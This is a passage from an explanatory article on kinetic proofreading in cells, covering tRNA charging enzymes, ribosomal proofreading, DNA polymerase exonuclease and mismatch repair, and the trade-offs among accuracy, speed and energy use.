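In a model by Koslover and colleagues, accuracy was highest at intermediate driving forces. When the driven step was too fast, molecules had no time to fall off before it happened, so the first test stopped working and only the second remained.

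### The 1976 experiment

Biochemists already had evidence that the isoleucine enzyme corrects itself. The enzyme charges transfer RNA in two reactions, first using ATP to activate the amino acid and then transferring it to the RNA. Fersht recounts that the enzyme often activated valine by mistake, yet the overall process was very accurate. When researchers added isoleucine's transfer RNA to enzyme holding activated valine, the activated valine broke down and no wrongly charged transfer RNA appeared.

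Hopfield's theory predicted how much ATP proofreading should use. If every activated amino acid ended up on a transfer RNA, the enzyme would use one ATP per charged transfer RNA, whatever the amino acid. With proofreading, it should use slightly more than one for isoleucine and many more for valine, because it would activate and discard many valines for each one it attached to a transfer RNA. Hopfield, Yamane and colleagues tested this in *Direct experimental evidence for kinetic proofreading in amino acylation of tRNAIle* (1976) by giving the bacterial enzyme either isoleucine or valine and measuring both the ATP it used and the transfer RNA it charged.

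The enzyme also removes amino acids from finished transfer RNAs and then uses more ATP to recharge them, which would have distorted the count. With isoleucine, this recharging accounted for about four fifths of the ATP used in half an hour. The researchers therefore added EF-Tu, a bacterial protein that binds charged transfer RNA and protects it. Without EF-Tu, they could not detect any charging with valine.

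| | Isoleucine (right) | Valine (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| ATP used per charged transfer RNA | 1.5 | 270 |
| Share of activated amino acids that the enzyme attached | 67% | 0.4% |
| Share that it discarded | 33% | 99.6% |

With isoleucine, the enzyme charged almost all of the transfer RNA within a minute and soon stopped using ATP. With valine, it had charged only about 1% after half an hour, but it kept using ATP throughout.

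The second row of the table gives the true-accept and false-accept rates of the proofreading step, and their ratio is 180. Earlier experiments had shown that the first test favours isoleucine by a factor of about 100. Together, the two factors imply an error rate of about 1 in 18,000. Hopfield and colleagues cautiously describe this as about 1 in 10,000 and warn against precise comparisons between numbers from different experiments. The factor of 180 is more reliable because it comes from a single set of measurements, and uncertainties in counting the ATP and the transfer RNA cancel in the ratio.

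The experiment points to proofreading because the extra ATP use depended so strongly on which amino acid the enzyme had. Extra ATP use alone would not show proofreading, since an enzyme might simply waste ATP. Although 100 and 180 are similar, the experiment does not show that the enzyme applied the same test twice. Later research found that it discards valine at a separate site with a different shape.

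An enzyme could also proofread without leaving this signature. Hopfield's *The energy relay* describes a hypothetical enzyme that stores energy from its reaction with one molecule and uses it to test the next. Rejected molecules would leave unchanged, and each unit of fuel would still yield one unit of product. Hopfield had no experimental evidence that any enzyme works this way, but the possibility means a normal fuel count does not rule out proofreading.

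DNA polymerase uses a variation of the same scheme, in which the molecule being tested also supplies the energy. Each new nucleotide arrives with three phosphate groups and loses two when it joins the strand. If the polymerase then removes the nucleotide, the nucleotide leaves with only one phosphate group, and the cell has used the energy without lengthening the DNA. Fersht measured how often wrong nucleotides pair with the template before proofreading. The most common mismatch, G with T, occurred once for every 12,000 correct pairings of A with T. Pairing is much more selective than the first test for isoleucine, but it still produces far more errors than remain in the finished DNA.

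### Proofreading on the ribosome

A charged transfer RNA arrives at the ribosome bound to GTP and to EF-Tu, the protein that Hopfield and colleagues used in 1976. The ribosome tests the match between the transfer RNA and the codon. Most near matches and all worse ones fall off at this stage, according to *Error-prone translation as a driver of proteostasis collapse and neurodegeneration*, a 2025 review. If the transfer RNA stays, EF-Tu splits the GTP, which is the driven step. The transfer RNA can still fall off after this, before its amino acid joins the chain.

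*Two proofreading steps amplify the accuracy of genetic code translation* (2016) found that the ribosome proofreads in two steps, not one as biochemists had long assumed. The experiments used mutant transfer RNAs that bind to EF-Tu with different strengths. The first step occurs after EF-Tu has split GTP but while it is still attached to the transfer RNA, and accuracy in this step rose in proportion to how strongly the two were bound. The second step occurs after EF-Tu leaves the ribosome. It increased accuracy further and did not seem to depend on EF-Tu.

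Images of ribosomes from human cells fit this sequence. Pavlov and colleagues point out that the images show transfer RNA on the ribosome in three situations: with the carrier protein before it splits GTP, with the protein after it splits GTP, and after the protein has left. They propose that human ribosomes also proofread twice. The images show that the necessary states exist, but not that transfer RNAs are discarded from each of them.

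Koslover and colleagues use published reaction rates to estimate the effect of proofreading, which they treat as a single step for simplicity. In their model, the first test favours the right transfer RNA by a factor of about 55 and the second by up to about 3,000. Because near matches are four times as common as the right transfer RNA, the first test alone would leave about 7 errors per 100 correct amino acids. With both tests at their best, the error rate would fall to about 1 in 40,000. They put the ribosome's actual error rate roughly ten times higher, at around 1 in 4,000, which is within the range other researchers have measured.

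Proofreading also makes up for weaknesses in the first test. The transfer RNA that carries the amino acid glutamate is unusually bad at rejecting certain wrong codons in that test. *Proofreading neutralizes potential error hotspots in genetic code translation by transfer RNAs* found that proofreading brings these errors below the usual rate of 1 in 2,000. For the mismatches that the first test rejects least reliably, proofreading stays about equally strong even as the first test weakens, so total accuracy falls much more slowly than it otherwise would.

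Besides proofreading, the ribosome improves its accuracy by increasing d itself. Pavlov and colleagues describe three nucleotides in the ribosome that bind to the paired codon and transfer RNA, and that can hold a correct pair more tightly than a mismatch. This makes each test stronger, and proofreading lets the ribosome use the stronger test more than once.

Some errors might still get through every test. A hydrogen atom in an RNA nucleotide occasionally shifts, producing a rare form in which a wrong pair, such as G with U (the RNA counterpart of T), has almost the same shape as a right one. Michael Topal and Jacques Fresco argued in 1976 that a nucleotide would stay in this form until the amino acid had joined the chain. If so, the wrong transfer RNA would fit at every stage, so repeating the test would not help. Pavlov and colleagues reject this as a general explanation for reading errors,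 because experiments show that proofreading does remove mismatches. They think the rare forms may still contribute to some errors, including the unusually frequent confusion of G with U, if the nucleotides can switch back to their normal form between tests. The second test would then catch some of the mismatches that the first had missed.

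## What do cells check a copy against?

Every proofreading test in a cell has to compare the new unit with a reference outside it, which is either the template or a binding site with a particular shape. A valine on isoleucine's transfer RNA is a normal valine, and it is an error only because of the transfer RNA that carries it. A T in a new strand of DNA is wrong only if the template has something other than an A opposite it.

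The ribosome's reference is the codon, which stays in place through both tests. Repeating the test works because a poor match stays bound for a random length of time. Repetition would not help against a wrong molecule that bound as tightly as the right one, because its discrimination factor d would be 1, and any power of 1 is still 1.

### A second site with a different test

A second test can also use a different criterion, which lets it catch errors that the first test is bad at rejecting. According to *Aminoacyl-tRNA synthetases*, Fersht proposed this arrangement, called the *double sieve*, to explain why the enzymes that attach amino acids to transfer RNA make so few mistakes.

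In isoleucine's enzyme, the first sieve is the site that activates the amino acid. It easily rejects amino acids that are too large, such as arginine, but lets in the smaller valine. The second sieve is an editing site that cuts amino acids off the transfer RNA. Valine fits into it, but isoleucine is too large. An amino acid therefore stays on the transfer RNA only if it is small enough for the first site and too large for the second. *Kinetic Proofreading at Single Molecular Level* puts the two sites about 3 nanometres apart, and the end of the charged transfer RNA has to move from one to the other.

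About half of the charging enzymes need some form of editing to reach a tolerable error rate, which *Negative catalysis by the editing domain of class I aminoacyl-tRNA synthetases* puts at about 1 in 3,300. The editing sites differ according to the mistakes each enzyme tends to make. *The role of tRNA identity elements in aminoacyl-tRNA editing* reports that the site in isoleucine's enzyme removes valine and cysteine, while the related site in leucine's enzyme removes isoleucine, the correct amino acid for the first enzyme. Size can't be the only criterion, because leucine and isoleucine have the same atoms in different arrangements. Valine's enzyme removes threonine, which is about as large as valine but has different chemical properties.

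Using separate tests can also reduce the number of right molecules that the enzyme discards. In the earlier example of Hopfield's scheme, right and wrong molecules differed only in how fast they left after the driven step. Ehrenberg and Blomberg consider an enzyme with two selection mechanisms, in which right molecules go on to become product d times as fast as wrong ones, and wrong molecules leave d times as fast as right ones. Let x be the rate at which right molecules leave, divided by the rate at which they become product. Then:

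share of right molecules kept = 1 / (1 + x)

share of wrong molecules kept = 1 / (1 + d²x)

With d = 100 and x = 0.01, the enzyme keeps 99% of the right molecules and only 1% of the wrong ones. If the two kinds differed only in how fast they left, the enzyme would keep half of the wrong ones at the same x. To keep only 1% of them, it would have to discard about half of the right molecules too. The isoleucine enzyme fell short of the ideal in the 1976 experiment, where it discarded a third of the isoleucine it had activated.

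### The exonuclease site of DNA polymerase

DNA polymerase first selects nucleotides partly by how strongly they pair with the template. *Fidelity in Archaeal Information Processing* estimates that the difference in pairing energy alone would allow about one error in 100. The polymerase makes far fewer errors than that because the pair must also fit the shape of its binding pocket. All four correct pairings (A with T, T with A, G with C and C with G) have almost the same size and shape, so one pocket fits them all, while most mismatches fit badly.

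The polymerase also works with an *exonuclease*, an enzyme that removes nucleotides from the end of a strand. Its active site is separate from the one that adds nucleotides, and in the bacterium *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*) the two sites are on different proteins within the copying machinery. A mismatch at the end of the new strand slows the addition of the next nucleotide. It also weakens the end's hold on the template, so the end is more likely to come loose and enter the exonuclease site. An error therefore slows copying and speeds up removal, as in Ehrenberg and Blomberg's model.

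Hoekstra, Depken and colleagues (2017), in *Switching between Exonucleolysis and Replication by T7 DNA Polymerase Ensures High Fidelity*, watched this process in the polymerase of a virus that infects bacteria. They held the DNA with optical tweezers, which use laser light to hold and pull tiny objects. The polymerase often paused and reversed direction. In the model they fitted to these movements, the polymerase usually lets go of the DNA, and the end of the new strand then tends to bind in the exonuclease site. The exonuclease removed far more nucleotides than the polymerase would have got wrong, so most of those it removed must have been correct.

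An exonuclease can also check another enzyme's work. *Bacillus subtilis*, a soil bacterium, uses two polymerases to copy its DNA, and only one of them has an exonuclease. *The mutational landscape of Bacillus subtilis conditional hypermutators* (Tanneur, Dervyn and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that this exonuclease also corrects the other polymerase's errors.

### How mismatch repair finds the new strand

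Some errors remain after the polymerase has moved on. A later system, *mismatch repair*, searches the finished double strand for pairs that do not match. A mismatch shows that one of the two nucleotides is wrong, but not which one. If G lies opposite T, the original pair could have been G with C or A with T.

*E. coli* solves this problem with a temporary chemical mark. An enzyme called Dam attaches a methyl group, a small cluster of one carbon and three hydrogen atoms, to the A in every GATC sequence. GATC reads the same on both strands, so each site normally carries two methyl groups, one per strand. Just after copying, only the old strand has them. Dam usually adds the missing ones within a few minutes, and until then the cell can tell which strand is new. Hou and Li (2026), in *Replication-coupled hemimethylation in Escherichia coli K-12*, describe the repair:

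1. The protein MutS binds to the mismatch.
2. A second protein, MutL, connects MutS to a third, MutH, and activates it.
3. MutH cuts the strand without a methyl group at a nearby GATC site.
4. Other enzymes remove the new strand from the cut to beyond the mismatch. DNA polymerase fills the gap, using the old strand as the template.

Hou and Li recount the main evidence that the methyl groups guide the repair. Lu, Clark and Modrich added mismatched DNA to an extract of *E. coli* cells, and the extract repaired the strand that lacked methyl groups. Later experiments showed that a single GATC site with a methyl group on only one strand was enough to direct the repair. Researchers also reproduced the whole process with purified proteins.

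If neither strand has methyl groups, as in mutants without Dam, MutH can cut either one. The review *Mismatch Repair* points out that a system unable to tell the strands apart would correct only half of the errors and turn the rest into permanent mutations. On average, this is no better than leaving the mismatches alone. An unrepaired mismatch produces one normal and one mutant daughter cell, because the strands separate at the next copying and each serves as a template. Repairing a random strand produces two normal daughters half of the time and two mutants the other half, which also averages one mutant per mismatch. Even a perfect detector of mismatches would therefore not reduce mutations without some way to identify the new strand.

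Once Dam has methylated both strands of a GATC site, MutH cannot cut it, so repair has to begin before Dam finishes methylating the new strand.

Most other bacteria, and all organisms whose cells have a nucleus, lack this methyl mark and MutH. Their version of MutL usually cuts the DNA itself. Tanneur and colleagues note that biologists still don't know how MutL finds the new strand in most of these organisms.

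### Multiplying the three stages

Researchers can measure what each stage contributes by disabling it and counting the extra mutations. *Extended sequence context shapes mutational bias in Escherichia coli* (Jago, Green and colleagues, 2026) combined 32 experiments in which *E. coli* accumulated mutations over many generations. Strains without mismatch repair mutated at about 120 times the normal rate, and strains without exonuclease proofreading at about 4,000 times. *The Spectrum of Replication Errors in the Absence of Error Correction* (Niccum, 2018) found that disabling mismatch repair in a strain that already lacked proofreading multiplied the rate by only 1.5. The rate without either system is therefore about 6,000 times normal.

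Normal *E. coli* cells gain about one mutation per 1,000 generations in a genome of 4.6 million base pairs. The table shows an error budget that combines these figures, and another for *B. subtilis* calculated from the mutation rates that Tanneur and colleagues measured or compiled.

| | *E. coli* | *B. subtilis* |
|---|---|---|
| Errors after base selection alone | 1 in 770,000 | 1 in 1.8 million |
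| Reduction by the exonuclease | 50-fold | 34-fold |
| Reduction by mismatch repair | 120-fold | 50-fold |
| Errors that remain | 1 in 4.6 billion | 1 in 3 billion |

For *E. coli*, 770,000 × 50 × 120 is about 4.6 billion. The first figure, an error rate of 1 in 770,000, is much lower than the 1 in 12,000 that Fersht measured, partly because he measured the most common mismatch and the lower rate is an average over all mismatches. Estimates for the other stages also vary. The review *Fidelity of DNA replication* gives a range of 10- to 1,000-fold for proofreading.

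The numbers in each column multiply to the right total because each stage was measured on the errors that normally reach it. The exonuclease figure comes from cells without mismatch repair, and the mismatch repair figure from cells with a working exonuclease. The simpler method of disabling each system separately in normal cells and multiplying the results would be correct only if each system's effect did not depend on whether the other was working. For *E. coli*, that method gives a 480,000-fold reduction (4,000 × 120), 80 times the true figure. For *B. subtilis*, where disabling the exonuclease alone raised the mutation rate 164-fold, it overstates the reduction about fivefold.

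### Are the stages independent?

The discrepancy seems to arise mainly because mismatch repair has a limited capacity. Without an exonuclease, *E. coli* makes about six errors per copy of its genome, compared with about one error in every eight copies when the exonuclease works. Mismatch repair cannot keep up with the extra errors, so disabling the exonuclease also partly disables mismatch repair. Tanneur and colleagues cite experiments in which *E. coli* regained mismatch repair when researchers made the cells produce more of the repair proteins.

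In *B. subtilis*, Tanneur and colleagues estimate that mismatch repair can handle up to about four errors per generation. According to their model, only 7% to 8% of the errors in cells without an exonuclease occur when mismatch repair is overloaded, but these cause at least three quarters of the mutations. This overload does not happen in every organism. *Mutator Suppression and Escape from Replication Error–Induced Extinction in Yeast* found that mismatch repair still removed more than 99% of errors in yeast cells whose main polymerase for one strand could not proofread. However, these cells had acquired other mutations that helped them survive, so they may not represent ordinary yeast.

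Tanneur and colleagues also consider whether the two systems might specialise in different errors, which could produce the same pattern without any overload. They think this is less likely to be the main explanation, because both systems correct mismatches made during copying. If the exonuclease and mismatch repair missed the same errors, disabling both would raise the mutation rate by more than the product of their separate effects, but in the experiments it rose by less.

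However, the exonuclease is most likely to miss the errors that the polymerase makes most often. How often the polymerase makes a particular error depends on the neighbouring nucleotides, and Tanneur and colleagues found that proofreading roughly squares the ratios between these error rates. If one error is 10 times as common as another before proofreading, it is about 100 times as common afterwards. A plausible reason is that both stages depend on how closely a mismatch resembles a correct pair.

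Mismatch repair partly makes up for this weakness. A and G are larger than C and T, and every correct pair has one large and one small nucleotide. Mismatches that also pair a large nucleotide with a small one, such as G with T, are the hardest for the exonuclease to reject, but mismatch repair is especially good at removing them. In *B. subtilis*, they account for about 99% of single-letter substitutions in cells without mismatch repair and about 75% in cells with it.

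The pattern is similar for the sequences around an error. Mismatch repair seldom missed errors in the sequences where the exonuclease often missed them. Mismatch repair may have evolved to correct the most common copying errors, but Tanneur and colleagues caution that there is another possible explanation. Where the polymerase makes few errors, a larger share of the remaining mutations may come from chemical damage that mismatch repair does not correct, which would make mismatch repair look less effective there than it is.

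Mismatch repair can also miss errors. *Modern Aspects of the Structural and Functional Organization* reports that MutS recognises every mismatch between two nucleotides except C with C. This probably does little harm, since Jago and colleagues found that the kind of mutation this mismatch would cause is the rarest.

### Errors that look correct

Some errors pass a test because they look correct at the time. Watson and Crick suggested that a nucleotide in a rare chemical form might pair with the wrong partner and cause a mutation. In DNA, G and T can briefly take the shape of a correct pair when one of them is in such a form or has become electrically charged. *NMR measurements of transient low-populated tautomeric and anionic Watson–Crick-like G·T/U* explains that these pairs can escape checks that depend on shape. As on the ribosome, a later test may still catch the mismatch once the nucleotides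 return to their usual forms.

Crystal structures of several polymerases show that mismatched bases can take the shape of a correct pair, but an error can also get through without that shape. *Watching right and wrong nucleotide insertion captures hidden polymerase fidelity checkpoints* followed a polymerase as it placed a C opposite an A, and the pair stayed distorted throughout.

A new strand can also slip while the polymerase copies a row of identical nucleotides. If the template has a row of Cs and one G in the new strand bulges out, the polymerase adds an extra G, which pairs correctly with the last C. When the bulge straightens, the extra G shifts opposite the next nucleotide in the template, where it may not match. In *E. coli* without mismatch repair, Jago and colleagues found that one type of mutation was about 50,000 times as common beside a row of seven Cs as at similar sites without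 one. With both mismatch repair and the exonuclease working, such rows had a negligible effect on this type of mutation.

None of these comparisons can detect a change in the template itself. C sometimes loses part of its structure and becomes U, which pairs with A. If this happens before copying, the polymerase adds an A, and the new strand matches the altered template. Tanneur and colleagues cite evidence that this is a substantial source of mutations in normal bacteria. Cells have separate repair enzymes that remove U, which is not normally part of DNA.

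A C that carries a methyl group is a harder case, because damage turns it into T, a normal part of DNA. This leaves T mismatched with G, and the damaged strand may be the old one, which mismatch repair would treat as correct. *E. coli* attaches methyl groups to C in the sequences CCAGG and CCTGG. Hou and Li describe a special repair system that corrects mismatches between T and G at these sites, but Jago and colleagues still count the sites among the places where *E. coli* mutates most often.

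## What does proofreading cost a cell?

Proofreading uses fuel, takes time and discards some correct molecules along with the wrong ones. Discarding a correct molecule after the driven step also wastes fuel and time, because the enzyme has already used the fuel and has to start again with another molecule. The discarded molecule may be undamaged. A charged transfer RNA that falls off the ribosome can bind again later, so the cell loses only the GTP and the time. But a nucleotide that the exonuclease cuts from a DNA strand needs two new phosphate groups before a polymerase can reuse it.

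### One proofreading stage in numbers

Consider a molecule that has just passed the driven step. It goes on to become product at rate k, whether it is right or wrong, but a right molecule leaves at rate m and a wrong one at rate dm. The improvement in accuracy has the same form as for the single binding test described earlier, and the fuel use follows from the share of right molecules that become product, k/(k + m):

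improvement in accuracy = (k + dm) / (k + m)

driven steps per right product = (k + m) / k

The second formula leaves out the fuel that wrong molecules use, which adds only about 1% if the first test has already removed 99% of them. The table shows the results for d = 100 and m = 1 per second. Its last column, 1/k, is the total time that right molecules spend at this stage for each one that becomes product.

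| k (per second) | Improvement in accuracy | Driven steps per right product | Right molecules discarded per product | Time at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10-fold | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 seconds |
| 1 | 50.5-fold | 2 | 1 | 1 second |
| 0.1 | 91-fold | 11 | 10 | 10 seconds |
| 0.01 | 99-fold | 101 | 100 | 100 seconds |

The first tenfold improvement takes very few driven steps per product. Going from 50.5-fold to 91-fold takes nine more steps, and going from 91-fold to 99-fold takes another 90.

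The formulas used by Pavlov and colleagues show where this steep rise comes from. If p is the share of right molecules that pass the stage, then:

improvement in accuracy = d − (d − 1) × p

Accuracy rises steadily as p falls, but the fuel needed per product is 1/p, which grows without limit as the improvement approaches d.

Accuracy and fuel use depend only on the ratio of k to m. If both rates were ten times as high, accuracy and fuel use would stay the same, but the stage would take a tenth of the time. In principle, then, an enzyme can work faster without losing accuracy, as long as its reactions can speed up.

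### Several mild checks or one severe check

Suppose a cell needs to improve accuracy 91-fold. A single stage with d = 100 takes 11 driven steps per right product. With two stages that each improve accuracy about 9.5-fold, each stage loses only 9% of the right molecules, so 1.2 right molecules have to enter per product. Even if each stage needed its own fuel, the two together would use 2.3 fuel molecules per product instead of 11. An uneven split is less efficient, since 1.8 right molecules would have to enter per product if one stage improved accuracy 45.5-fold and the other twofold.

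Ehrenberg and Blomberg prove that the arrangement that uses the least ATP discards the same fraction of right molecules at every stage. Their example is an enzyme with a d of 50 that must reach an error rate of 1 in 50,000. In their model, right molecules also go forward faster than wrong ones, so each stage can be more selective than in the table above. Even so, with one proofreading stage the enzyme works close to its limit and wastes a lot of ATP. With ten stages, it discards only 3% of the right amino acids. The waste falls most between one stage and five.

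Yu, Kolomeisky and Igoshin (2021), in *The energy cost and optimal design of networks for biological discrimination*, derived the smallest amount of fuel that proofreading can use at a given error rate. For Hopfield's scheme with one proofreading step, the minimum is:

C = (1 − η²d²) / ((1 + η)(ηd² − 1))

Here η is the error rate, the number of wrong products per right one, and C is the number of fuel molecules used on discarded molecules per product. C is zero at an error rate of 1/d, which needs no proofreading, and becomes infinite as the error rate approaches 1/d². For d = 100 and an error rate of 1 in 5,050 (the second row of the table, after a perfect first test), C is 1.02. The enzyme discards one right molecule and 0.02 wrong ones per product.

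Their formula for several steps shows that extra steps bring diminishing returns. With d = 100, a single proofreading step cannot reach an error rate of 1 in 100,000. Two steps can reach it with 1.1 extra fuel molecules per product, three steps with 0.34, and an unlimited number with 0.08. Doubling d to 200 with two steps would lower the extra fuel to 0.26 molecules per product, a larger reduction than adding a third step. Yu and colleagues suggest that this may be why proofreading with many steps is rare in nature.

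### Much faster for slightly more error

Proofreading with many steps becomes very slow if an enzyme uses each step at close to full strength. The average time to make a product then grows exponentially with the number of steps. If each of ten steps discards half of the correct molecules, for example, only one attempt in 1,024 succeeds.

In *Speed, dissipation, and error in kinetic proofreading*, Murugan, Huse and Leibler (2012) found conditions under which proofreading becomes exponentially faster while the error rate rises only somewhat. They compared proofreading to the growth of microtubules, protein filaments that alternate between growing and shrinking. A microtubule that starts to shrink may lose only part of its length before it grows again. Similarly, a molecule that leaves the path to the product might rejoin it partway along rather than at the start.

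Murugan and Vaikuntanathan (2015), in *Biological implications of dynamical phases in non-equilibrium networks*, explain why this helps. When molecules leave the path about as often as they rejoin it, a small difference in how often they leave is enough to make right molecules tend to move forward and wrong ones tend to slip back. The average time for a right molecule to finish then grows only in proportion to the number of steps. The error rate still falls exponentially with the number of steps, though each step reduces it by less than the maximum possible. The time per product also varies widely, so some right molecules take much longer than average.

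According to the 2012 paper, the charging of transfer RNA and protein synthesis on the ribosome might work this way. This possibility is theoretical and depends on whether discarded molecules can rejoin the path partway.

### Where real enzymes sit

Yu and colleagues compared the fuel that three real systems use for proofreading with the minimum needed for their error rates. They used measured reaction rates and kept the ratios between the rates for right and wrong molecules fixed. The polymerase of T7, a virus that infects bacteria, uses only 4.3% more fuel on proofreading than the minimum for its error rate, which they put at about 1 in 100 million. It discards roughly 8 right nucleotides for every 10,000 it keeps. In principle, it could reach an error rate of 1 in 10 billion, but it would then discard about one nucleotide for each one it kept and use about twice as much energy to copy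 DNA. The polymerase's actual error rate is uncertain, since *Error-speed correlations in biopolymer synthesis* (2019) uses another model and gives 1 in a million.

The enzyme that charges transfer RNA with isoleucine uses 2.6 times the minimum energy needed for proofreading. Proofreading is a small part of the enzyme's energy use, so its total use per charged transfer RNA is less than 20% above the optimum. The enzyme uses the extra energy because it activates amino acids quickly, which lets through about twice as many errors as necessary before proofreading. Activating them more slowly would save energy but produce less charged transfer RNA.

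The ribosome of *E. coli* is furthest from its minimum, which is zero. Yu and colleagues calculate that it could reach its actual error rate without proofreading if its first test worked at its best. That would require the last step to be about 700 times slower, or the earlier steps to be much faster. The earlier steps cannot speed up much, because the transfer RNA already binds almost as fast as diffusion allows. Slowing the last step would leave the cell making proteins far too slowly. *Thermodynamic uncertainty relation to assess biological processes* (2021) models a ribosome that adds about 16 amino acids per second, so a protein of 300 amino acids takes 19 seconds. If the whole process became 700 times slower, the same protein would take more than three and a half hours.

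Proofreading makes the ribosome about 20 times more accurate at its actual speed, so it can work fast and still be reasonably accurate. *Thermodynamic cost, speed, fluctuations, and error reduction of biological copy machines* (2020) cites calculations in which the ribosome's speed is close to its maximum while its error rate is far above its minimum, which suggests that evolution has favoured speed. Speed probably isn't the only thing that matters, though, because in models of this kind an enzyme that runs one or two percent below its top speed can save a significant amount of energy and remain accurate.

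These comparisons show how close an enzyme is to a calculated optimum, but not why it evolved that way. The explanation based on speed is most convincing for the ribosome, because protein synthesis may limit how fast bacteria grow.

### Accuracy that uses less energy

Whether greater accuracy takes more energy depends on how an enzyme tells molecules apart, so the pattern in the table may not always hold. Berx and Proesmans (2024), in *Trade-offs and thermodynamics of energy-relay proofreading*, distinguish two ways. In energetic discrimination, the enzyme binds the right molecule more tightly. In kinetic discrimination, the right molecule has a lower energy barrier to cross, so it reacts faster.

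In a single copying step that can run in reverse, speed affects accuracy in opposite ways under energetic and kinetic discrimination. With energetic discrimination, wrong units come off more easily, so accuracy is highest as speed and energy use approach zero and wrong units have time to come off. With kinetic discrimination, a lower barrier makes right units attach faster but also come off faster. Near equilibrium, these two effects cancel and the enzyme doesn't discriminate between right and wrong units. Accuracy is highest when copying is too fast for units to come off, but the energy used per unit then grows without limit.

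Combining the two strategies in a single step cannot lower the error rate below what the better one achieves alone. Measured reaction rates suggest that real polymerases differ in which strategy they use. The T7 polymerase appears to use one, and the polymerase that copies DNA in human mitochondria appears to use the other.

With energetic discrimination, a more accurate copy can take less energy, but it takes the cell longer to make. Without proofreading, accuracy still cannot exceed the discrimination factor.

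Slowing down can also make proofreading less accurate. *Identifying feasible operating regimes for early T-cell recognition* models how T cells, a type of immune cell, tell foreign molecules from the body's own. When molecules in the model can occasionally enter a late stage without passing the early tests, the error rate rises sharply at very low speed and energy use. So few molecules then take the main path that those that skipped the early tests make up a larger share of the total.

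### Proofreading without extra fuel molecules

In Hopfield's energy relay, the hypothetical scheme mentioned earlier, the enzyme does not need to split extra fuel molecules to proofread. Berx and Proesmans analyse a version that works as follows:

1. **Storing energy.** The enzyme makes a product, and the energy released by that reaction puts the enzyme into a high-energy state.
2. **Binding.** The next molecule binds to the enzyme in this state.
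3. **Keeping or discarding.** The molecule either becomes product, which returns the enzyme to the high-energy state, or leaves, which drops the enzyme to its ground state.
4. **Starting again.** From the ground state, the enzyme makes its next product without proofreading and so stores energy again.

The relay still uses energy, which it gets from making the product. In DNA replication, for example, the energy would come from the reaction that joins a nucleotide to the strand. Each discard uses up the stored energy, so the enzyme can discard at most one molecule per product on average. The enzyme also doesn't proofread the first unit in each run, and Berx and Proesmans describe frequent errors at the start of a run as the hallmark of the mechanism.

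They found that the relay uses less energy than standard proofreading at some reaction rates. They consider the evidence for relays in real enzymes strong, partly because DNA polymerases can exist in several states and their behavior depends on their earlier activity. A relay needs this kind of memory, but an enzyme could have it without using it to proofread.

### When proofreading saves time

Proofreading can also make copying faster by removing mismatches, which stall the polymerase before it can add the next nucleotide. *Conditioning as a route to stereotyped behavior in growing populations* (2026) reports that a single mismatch slows accurate DNA polymerases by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

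Ravasio, Husain and colleagues (2024), in *A minimal scenario for the origin of non-equilibrium order*, include these stalls in the time it takes to copy a strand of L nucleotides:

copying time = L × t + L × μ × s

Here t is the time per nucleotide without stalls, μ is the error rate and s is the length of a stall. Proofreading increases t, because the enzyme removes some correct nucleotides, but it lowers μ. It saves time overall if the stalls it prevents would have taken more time than it adds.

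*Error-speed correlations in biopolymer synthesis* gives rates for T7 polymerase. The polymerase adds 300 nucleotides per second after a correct one but only 0.01 per second after a wrong one, so an uncorrected error stalls it for an average of 100 seconds. Without proofreading, the paper's model gives an error rate of 1 in 10,000, so copying 10,000 nucleotides would take about 133 seconds, including one 100-second stall. With proofreading, the end of the strand usually moves to the exonuclease site within a second, and the total falls to about 34 seconds. This rough estimate ignores the possibility that a stalled polymerase detaches from the DNA.

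Stalling also reduces the fuel that proofreading uses. The end of the strand moves to the exonuclease site at a rate of 0.2 per second after a right nucleotide and 2.3 per second after a wrong one. These rates differ only about twelvefold, but copying continues 30,000 times more slowly after a wrong nucleotide. As a result, the strand moves to the exonuclease site after 99.6% of wrong nucleotides but only about 1 in 1,500 right ones. If copying continued equally fast after both, the strand would move there after fewer than 1% of wrong nucleotides. The simple model at the start of this section uses equal rates, so it overstates how much fuel this enzyme uses for proofreading.

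Ravasio and colleagues also simulated the evolution of a polymerase, selecting only for copying speed. The error rate fell anyway. Copying time excluding stalls rose, but proofreading reduced the total copying time while using more energy.

The experimental evidence comes from 213 variants of a viral-type DNA polymerase from yeast. The variants that made fewer errors tended to be faster, across a ten-thousandfold range of error rates. However, the measure of speed was the number of copies the polymerase maintained of a plasmid, a small piece of DNA separate from the chromosomes. This number also depends on how long the polymerase stays attached to the DNA. A mutation that damages the enzyme could also make it both less accurate and less active for reasons unrelated to stalling. A follow-up project, *Experimental evolution of kinetic proofreading*, aims to resolve this by measuring both speed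 and error rate for every single mutant of a polymerase.

The work began when the Chicago group noticed that mutant polymerases that made more errors were slower, the opposite of what it had expected. The group published its results in *Science* in February 2026, according to UChicago News' *UChicago scientists clock a driving factor in the evolution of error correction*. Kabir Husain, one of the lead authors, compares a mismatch to a wrong jigsaw piece that makes the next piece hard to place. If stalling was common early in the history of life, error correction could have evolved before accuracy was useful in itself.

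An enzyme can benefit from proofreading without recognising errors. *When proofreading improves both speed and accuracy* (Biswas and Mahadevan, 2026) models an enzyme that removes the last unit after a random time, whether it is right or wrong. Wrong units are more likely to be removed because they stay at the end of the strand longer. A small amount of this random removal lowers the error rate whenever the average stall after a wrong unit is longer than the usual wait between units.

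Whether it also saves time depends on how much the stalls vary. If stalls take up nearly all the time, the condition is:

standard deviation of stall length / average stall length > √(2μ − 1)

When fewer than half of the units are wrong, the expression under the root is negative and random removal always saves time in this limit. When more than half are wrong, removal helps only if the stalls vary enough in length that some are worth interrupting. Variation therefore matters mainly in very error-prone processes, such as some kinds of self-assembly.

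Not every kind of proofreading saves time. In Biswas and Mahadevan's standard model of T-cell activation, a slight increase in discarding always slows the average response. The steps that lead to a signal take a fairly predictable time, so there are no unusually long delays for a restart to avoid.

### Are the trade-offs only limits?

Yang and Dill (2026), in *Nonequilibrium Theory for Molecular Machine Design*, argue that speed, accuracy and energy use conflict only when an enzyme reaches the limits of its reaction rates. One such limit is how many right molecules it can bind per second:

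right molecules used + right molecules discarded ≤ right molecules the enzyme can bind

Below this limit, an enzyme can produce more without discarding less. At the limit, every correct molecule it discards takes the place of one that could have become product. Yang and Dill calculated reaction rates that would make the T7 polymerase faster, more accurate and more economical at the same time. Whenever a reaction reached its limit in the calculation, they raised that limit tenfold and continued. The three goals are therefore compatible in principle, but a real enzyme may be unable to raise its limits, as the ribosome's binding rate illustrates.

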